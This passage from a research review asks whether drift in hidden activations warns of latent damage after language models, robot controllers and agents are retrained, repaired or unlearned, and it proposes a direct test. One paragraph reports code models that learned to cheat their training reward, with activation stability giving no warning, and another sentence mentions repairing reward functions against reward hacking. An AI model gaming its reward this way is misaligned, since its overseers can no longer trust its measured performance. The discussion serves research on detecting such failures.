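Other preprints from 2026 report that internal signs come first. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained language models in repeated rounds, called generations, on text written by their own earlier versions. The main experiment used a small transformer and a collection of simple stories, with five random seeds.

The main warning sign was a fall in entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions. Zhang dated the warning to the generation in which entropy dropped below half its starting value. Visible collapse began when perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, permanently exceeded five times its lowest value so far. The median warning came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6.

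Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles don't fit that claim. If the quartiles were calculated in the usual way, two warnings came at generation 6 or later, and at most one run collapsed after generation 6. The definition of the warning was also flexible, because Zhang could date it by a measure of drift when entropy was ambiguous.

Another experiment with GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, shows how much the lead depends on the thresholds. Half of GPT-2's starting entropy is 1.74.

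| Generation | Entropy, unregulated run | Perplexity, unregulated run | Entropy, run with 10% real text | Perplexity, run with 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the unregulated run, entropy crossed the threshold at generation 4, three generations before perplexity reached five times its minimum. But perplexity had already more than doubled by then, so anyone watching perplexity would have seen the problem at the same time. With 10% real text, entropy crossed the threshold at generation 2 but the model never collapsed, so this was a false alarm.

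Entropy is also calculated from a model's outputs, so it is one of the behavioural measurements that drift has to outperform. Zhang also measured changes in hidden activations, by averaging the activations over all the prompts and comparing successive generations. The change between generations shrank before the collapse, so an engineer watching for unusually large drift would have been looking for the wrong change.

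Zhang also tried to repair one model at several points by training it briefly on a little real text. After repair, the generation 2 checkpoint reached a perplexity of 64, and the generation 4 checkpoint did better, at 57. Results became clearly worse only at generation 6 (92) and generation 8 (124). This is weak evidence that the model was getting harder to repair before anyone could see a problem.

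Acting on the warning brought no clear benefit either. One controller reduced the share of synthetic text as entropy fell. It prevented collapse and ended with a perplexity of 11.9, but a constant share, set afterwards to match the controller's average, did better, at 10.9. Zhang points out that nobody would know the right constant share in advance.

### The shape of the activations during fine-tuning

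In another preprint, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four language models, with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. At each checkpoint they ran the same fixed set of prompts through the model and treated the activations for each prompt as a point in space.

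Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud of points. It links all points closer than some distance, then increases the distance and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Malhotra and colleagues measured how fast the pattern of loops and the models' next-word probabilities each changed between checkpoints.

In five of nine runs, the shape changed fastest one checkpoint before the outputs did. In the other four, both changed fastest at the same checkpoint. Checkpoints were saved every five steps, so that was the smallest lead detectable. The lead is measured between the peaks of the two changes, and each peak may come well after the change starts.

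The experiment did not measure later harm, so it gives no false-alarm rate. In the three models without earlier instruction training, the activations reorganised while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2% to 3%. The next-word probabilities did change, so a more sensitive behavioural test could detect something the refusal rate missed. In the fourth model, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, but harmlessness training is meant to produce this change.

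The early burst of change also looked much the same whether a model was learning to be helpful or harmless. The burst also appeared in simpler statistics, such as the movement of the cloud's centre. The pattern of loops kept changing after those statistics settled, but nobody has shown that this later change predicts damage.

### An early signal that preceded improvement

A diagnostic for image networks produced a longer lead but did not reliably distinguish good changes from bad ones. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, a preprint, fits a small clustering model to a network's activations and records β, which rises as the fitted clusters become tighter. Theory gives a critical value,

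β_c = 1 / λ

where λ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. Once β exceeds β_c, the state in which all the cluster centres coincide becomes unstable, and the activations can start to divide into groups. The ratio β/β_c requires no labels and does not affect training.

Yang trained an image network with DINO, a method in which a network learns from unlabelled images by matching the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. One run omitted a step that keeps the copy's outputs sharp, and another used batches of 32 images instead of 256. In both, the ratio diverged from the normal run's at epoch 2 of 50, while accuracy at grouping the images didn't diverge until epoch 10. The run without sharpening ended at about 25% accuracy, compared with 55% for the normal run, but the run with small batches reached about 70%.

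An eight-epoch lead would be useful if an engineer could use it to predict the outcome. Yang argues that different paths of the ratio lead to different outcomes, but ran each condition only once and chose the alarm thresholds after seeing the results. The comparison also requires a healthy run of the same training, which engineers may not have for a new correction.

The ratio gave an even earlier signal in small transformers learning modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such networks can memorise their examples long before they solve new ones. The ratio passed 1 within about 60 steps in all 15 runs. With strong weight decay, the networks in the main setting solved new problems after about 8,900 steps. Without weight decay, all three networks still failed after 50,000 steps, although their ratios had risen higher than those of any successful network. Passing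 1 was therefore at most a sign that a network could begin to organise its activations into groups, not that it would learn to generalise.

### Conditions that determine the order

Whether behaviour or representation changes first depends partly on which weights a correction can alter. The robot arm studied by Wołczyk and colleagues could lose its old skills only if its internal representations drifted, because the output layers for those skills received no training at first. If a correction also trains the output layer, behaviour can change while the information in the layers below stays intact.

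In the grammar experiment, some early change in the hidden features, as well as in the output layer, must have helped the networks stop using the higher-level deleted rules. The researchers also trained a simplified version that could respond to weight changes only in the way the original network would have responded to very small ones, and it stopped using those rules more slowly than the full network did. A broad measure of drift might therefore have changed along with behaviour while q stayed close to 1.

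The order in which behaviour and representation change also depends on what the new data require. When some expansions were removed, the old representation was still useful, and it persisted long after the old behaviour had gone. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level, the networks had to learn new associations, and their representation scores changed in step with their predictions as they relearned one level after another. A correction that teaches a robot arm a new way to open drawers may be closer to replacing the rules, while one that only discourages a bad grasp resembles removing expansions.

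A suppressed fault would probably still be represented after a short correction at a low learning rate. A long correction with a high learning rate or strong weight decay would be more likely to erode that representation, along with other unused abilities. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so applying this to agents is still an inference. Agents may differ because one that stops using a grasp also stops visiting the states where it would have practised it.

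## Studies of repaired agents and the design of a direct test

Engineers who correct agents often check for side effects, but almost entirely in the agents' behaviour. Their experiments show how much harm careful behavioural checks can find, and so how much is left to detect through representation drift.

### Repairs that protect working behaviour

Lu and colleagues repaired two small simulated controllers. One steers an underwater vehicle that must stay within a set range of distances from a pipe. The other drives a weak car that must build up speed to climb out of a valley, a standard exercise called Mountain Car. They divided the starting states into small regions and ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in a region. The verifier never certifies a region where the controller can fail, but it may not certify every region where the controller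 always succeeds. They also ran the controller from 100 sample starting states in each region to look for failures.

The repair method makes small random changes to the network's weights and tends to keep those that improve a failing region. The protected version also rejects any change that causes a sampled failure in a region the verifier had approved. The last column of the table was calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

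| Controller and repair | Approved regions that lost approval | Failing regions fixed | Regions that began to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 9 of 141 | 730 of 896 | 0 |
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 0 of 141 | 730 of 896 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, unprotected | 29 of 366 | 189 of 523 | 29 |
| Mountain Car, protected | 0 of 366 | 123 of 523 | 10 |

On Mountain Car, the unprotected repair raised the number of approved regions from 366 to 485, but that total does not show the 29 losses. Even the protected repair caused ten regions to fail. Because the method protected only approved regions, these ten must have been among the 11 where sampling had found no failure but the verifier had given no proof.

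After the repair, the verifier no longer approved the nine underwater regions, although none of their sampled starts failed. The repair may have left the controller closer to failure there, or the new weights may simply have been harder to analyse. A lost proof is therefore another possible warning of latent damage, and it can be detected without hidden activations. But these networks had only two hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, and the verifier still took about half an hour per region on Mountain Car.

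Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, protected old behaviour by keeping the repaired agent's actions close to the original's. Their agents work alongside a safety controller, which looks a few steps ahead and takes over when it predicts danger. A naive repair trains the agent to copy recordings of these runs, which include both its own actions and the controller's. The more careful repair first brings the recordings closer to the original agent's behaviour while keeping them safe, then trains on them.

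In the researchers' version of Mountain Car, the original agent reached the summit in 83.8 steps on average but broke a speed limit there. The naive repair obeyed the limit and took 89.3 steps, while the careful one took 84.9. In a driving simulator, the researchers repaired a car that skidded on an icy patch of a roundabout, then removed the ice. The naively repaired car still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane, while the carefully repaired car stayed in the middle.

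A test on ice alone could not have revealed that fault, but it would have given some warning, because the naively repaired car already drove more roughly there. Its speed dropped as low as 2.4 metres per second, compared with 5.2 for the other car.

### Unlearning judged by poor performance

Ye and colleagues tested unlearning on agents that navigate around obstacles to a target in a grid. Training an agent to perform badly in one grid raised its average number of steps there from 19.3 to 55.8 and lowered its reward from −44 to −273.5. Its results in the other grids stayed about the same, apart from slight shifts in a few, a side effect the researchers call over-unlearning. They largely avoided it with a second method, which alters the grid, for example by adding obstacles, and retrains the agent there. They also checked how well an observer could reconstruct the forgotten grid from the agent's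 actions.

An agent retrained from scratch without the forgotten grid still performed well in it, because general skills such as avoiding obstacles carried over. An unlearned agent does much worse there than this agent, which had never seen the grid. The unlearned agent's network may still contain the layout while producing bad moves, much as the language models in the grammar experiment kept representing rules they had stopped using. Measuring reward, steps and actions cannot show whether the layout remains. Retraining a probe to detect the obstacles' positions might help, as might measuring how quickly the agent relearns the grid.

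### Equal success with more collisions

In one comparison from *AeroRSI*, two corrected agents had almost the same success rate, but one crashed more often. The agents fly a simulated drone according to written instructions. When a flight fails, the simulator returns to a state shortly before the failure and tries other actions. It accepts an action as a repair if the agent can then continue safely. The agent trains on these repairs and on its own existing outputs for 1,990 states that need no repair.

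Without the rehearsal, the success rate after one round was 57.5% instead of 57.6%, but collisions rose from 29.5% to 32.0% of flights. Turns also rose from 15.8% to 19.6% of the agent's actions. Counting actions was enough to detect this change.

Small differences like these need careful interpretation because flying the same agent twice over the 3,005 test routes changed the outcome on about a quarter of them and moved the overall success rate by up to two points. In a route-by-route comparison, however, the increase in collisions was larger than chance would easily explain.

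Comparing outcomes case by case also separates repair from harm. *RIPPLE* (2026) did this for agents that write software. With its method, 8.8% of tasks went from failed to solved and 2.3% went from solved to failed, for a net gain of 6.5 points. But when the researchers gave an agent a longer attempt without the new training, 3.5% of tasks went from solved to failed. A newly failed task is therefore weak evidence of damage unless engineers know how often two runs of the original agent disagree.

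A repair can also expose a fault that was already there. A drone that no longer hits the first tree on its route may now reach a second tree and hit it. Engineers can test whether the repair caused the second crash by starting the original agent just past the first tree.

*AeroRSI* also tested the repaired agent under an altitude limit of 15 metres. The agent had learned to climb over obstacles, and its median peak height had risen from 10 metres to 36. It kept 13.2 points of its 16.2-point gain under the limit, even though the limit could have made this skill useless.

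Three rounds of repair raised the success rate from 46.4% to 57.6%, then 66.0%, then 67.5%, though the last increase was within the noise. The comparison without rehearsal covers only the first round, so it is unclear whether the extra turning would have made later learning harder.

### The fall at the start of fine-tuning

Further training can cause a drop in performance that looks like lasting damage but then disappears. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) trained agents on recordings of simulated robots and then let them practise live. When the agents practised with soft actor-critic, their scores fell to near-random levels in two of three tasks before recovering. They eventually did better than agents trained from scratch. More cautious algorithms largely avoided the drop but learned slowly.

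The researchers trace much of the problem to the value network. Training on recordings does not correct its estimates for states missing from the recordings. If one of those estimates is far too high and the agent reaches that state, training passes the error back to the action that led there, and the agent starts to prefer a worse route. The estimate comes down only after the agent gathers more experience. After 10,000 updates, the agents had shifted towards actions that the initial value network rated more highly. Checking the initial network's estimates before live practice might therefore have shown which way the policy would go wrong.

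*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also attributes failures to value estimates that diverge during fine-tuning. Wang, White and White mention collapsing representations as another proposed explanation, but they base their diagnosis on value estimates rather than hidden activations.

Whether an agent counts as damaged depends partly on how long engineers wait for it to recover. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median run took 12,000 steps to regain its starting score, and all 24 runs did so within 38,000. A check after 10,000 steps would have counted at least half of them as harmed. Other agents take much longer. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that one fine-tuning method left agents worse off in almost every case. When the researchers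 extended training to a million steps for the one-legged robot Hopper, its score fell sharply, recovered and then passed its starting level.

### The closest internal measurements

The repair and unlearning experiments did not compare hidden activations before and after the correction. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) comes closer because it reports measurements from robot policies during fine-tuning. These policies continued to learn by imitation during live practice, but without the recordings they had first trained on. The policy network's feature rank fell sharply, its actions became much less varied, and its performance dropped sharply. The paper attributes the loss of variety to the collapse in features, but it describes that loss as immediate, so engineers could have detected the problem by watching the actions. Performance also declined visibly, so the experiment did not test for damage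 hidden behind a good score.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, some with a way to cheat during training and some without. The researchers located the directions in the activations that represented three concepts, before and after training. Each direction after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means an identical direction. Frozen probes based on the original directions should therefore still work. However, the directions were equally stable in both kinds of model, so their stability gave no warning that training had taught one kind to cheat.

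Other researchers have used later training to find out how hard a loss is to reverse. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, a language model's mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 after training on other subjects, but a short period of mathematics training quickly restored it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected the reward function instead of the agent, then trained new agents with the corrected function. The repair mostly held up under longer training, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

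No published study appears to have measured drift in corrected agents with equal scores and then checked which agents did worse in later training, though one may exist, particularly among studies of unlearning. The evidence that drift warns of latent damage in corrected agents is therefore still indirect.

### How to run a direct test

Engineers could start with many separately trained robot arms that all fail to open drawers. They would copy each arm's policy several times and correct the copies in different ways, including ordinary fine-tuning, repair with and without protection for old skills, and direct weight edits. To test unlearning, they would need a separate group of arms with a habit to remove. Within each group, they would keep only the copies whose average return after correction falls within a narrow range. If an arm succeeds 90% of the time, its measured success rate over 1,000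 trials has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a range much narrower than that would do little to match the copies more closely.

Matching the arms on return would give them all nearly the same score, so the score could hardly predict which arms would do badly later. Comparing drift with return alone would therefore be unfair. The engineers would need to compare drift with the best behavioural tests they could devise.

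Each corrected arm would also need a control. A copy of the original agent trained as usual for just as long, like the one used to measure background drift, would show how much plasticity agents lose in ordinary training. For a direct weight edit, a random edit of the same size would be a better control.

The engineers would draw sets of reference states from the original arm's runs, the corrected arm's runs and unfamiliar conditions, and would include states that the corrected arm might stop visiting. For each set, they would calculate debiased CKA, frozen and retrained probe accuracy, and feature rank separately for the policy and value networks.

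Researchers would also measure behavioural alternatives to representation drift. The most important are action divergence on the same reference states and success in episodes that start in states the corrected arm no longer visits. They should also compare value estimates with the returns the arm earns, and record the number of updates used in each correction. In the maze experiment by Huang's group, ranking the agents by number of training steps worked as well as ranking them by share of active units.

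An arm's response to small disturbances is another useful rival to representation drift as a warning of latent damage. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) warns that an equal success rate can hide a policy that is still faulty. In that study, engineers repaired a compressed robot policy that had failed after being trained to copy a larger one. They then added increasingly large fixed errors to the height commands of both policies. The repaired policy's successes fell from 22 of 36 trials to none, in much the same pattern as the larger policy's. If a repaired arm failed at much smaller errors than its original, its behaviour alone would reveal its fragility.

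Every arm, including the originals and controls, would then go through the same further training. The new task, perhaps stacking boxes, should have nothing to do with drawers, or the original arm's fault would put it at a disadvantage. The harm H to a corrected arm would be the original arm's success rate after this training minus the corrected arm's. Suppose the original reaches 85%, the corrected arm 70% and the control 80%. H would be 15 points, but ordinary training of the same length would account for five of them, leaving ten as the estimated effect of the correction.

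The engineers would repeat the training with several random seeds and record performance throughout to distinguish a temporary drop from a lasting one. To test distribution shift, they would keep the weights fixed and run other copies with heavier objects or noisy sensors. They would need to analyze these results separately, because an arm can handle heavy objects badly and still learn new tasks well.

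The engineers should next set the alarm threshold using some of the arms and test it on the rest, keeping all copies of one original in the same group. Otherwise, quirks shared by related arms could make the threshold look more accurate than it is. They should also test the alarm on a correction method not used to set the threshold, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that the same amount of activation change came with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods.

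Researchers would then compare forecasts of H based on behaviour alone, on drift alone and on both. If drift improved the forecasts only when combined with behaviour, just the weaker form of the warning claim would hold.

The test would need many arms because damaged ones may be rare. If an alarm caught 8 of 10 damaged arms, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it would narrow to about 71% to 87%. If one correction in ten did damage, finding 100 damaged arms would take about 1,000 corrections. *AeroRSI* needed about 100 GPU hours for each round of repair, so 1,000 corrections on that scale would take about 100,000 GPU hours, not counting any later training. Small simulated robots would be a more practical start.

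### What an operator could do with an alarm

Suppose the test produced an alarm with the following results on 100 new agents. The numbers are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Undamaged | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The alarm flags 80% of the damaged agents and 20% of the undamaged ones. Because undamaged agents are much more common, only 8 of its 26 warnings (about 31%) are correct. An operator who scrapped every flagged agent would discard 18 undamaged ones.

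The alarm could still help her decide which agents to put through a resource-intensive test. If she trained a copy of each flagged agent further, she would run 26 tests instead of 100 and could find eight of the ten damaged agents. Testing 26 agents chosen at random would find two or three on average. While she waited for the results, she could keep the original agent in service if its fault was tolerable, or postpone further updates to the corrected one. The drift measurements might also help her design the tests. If most of the change appeared in states with an object in the gripper, she could start some trials from those states.

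The alarm would still miss two damaged agents. Among the agents with no alarm, 2.7% would be damaged, compared with 10% of the whole group. That rate might be acceptable for a program that plays video games, but the operator of a robot that lifts patients might test all 100 agents, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

The value of a warning also depends on how often corrections do damage. If b is the share of agents with damage, s the share of damaged agents the alarm catches and f the share of undamaged agents it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct warnings is

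sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With the same alarm, about 63% of warnings would be right if 30% of agents were damaged, but only 4% would be right if 1% were damaged. An operator would need a realistic estimate of b, the share of agents that are damaged, for her own kind of correction. The repair experiments are too few and too varied to provide one.

She would also need to know what her other tests could find. Suppose episodes started in unvisited states would have caught seven of the same eight damaged agents. Measuring drift as well would then find only one more, and could lead to up to 18 unnecessary investigations. If those episodes caught only two of the eight, measuring drift would find six more, and the extra investigations would be much easier to justify.
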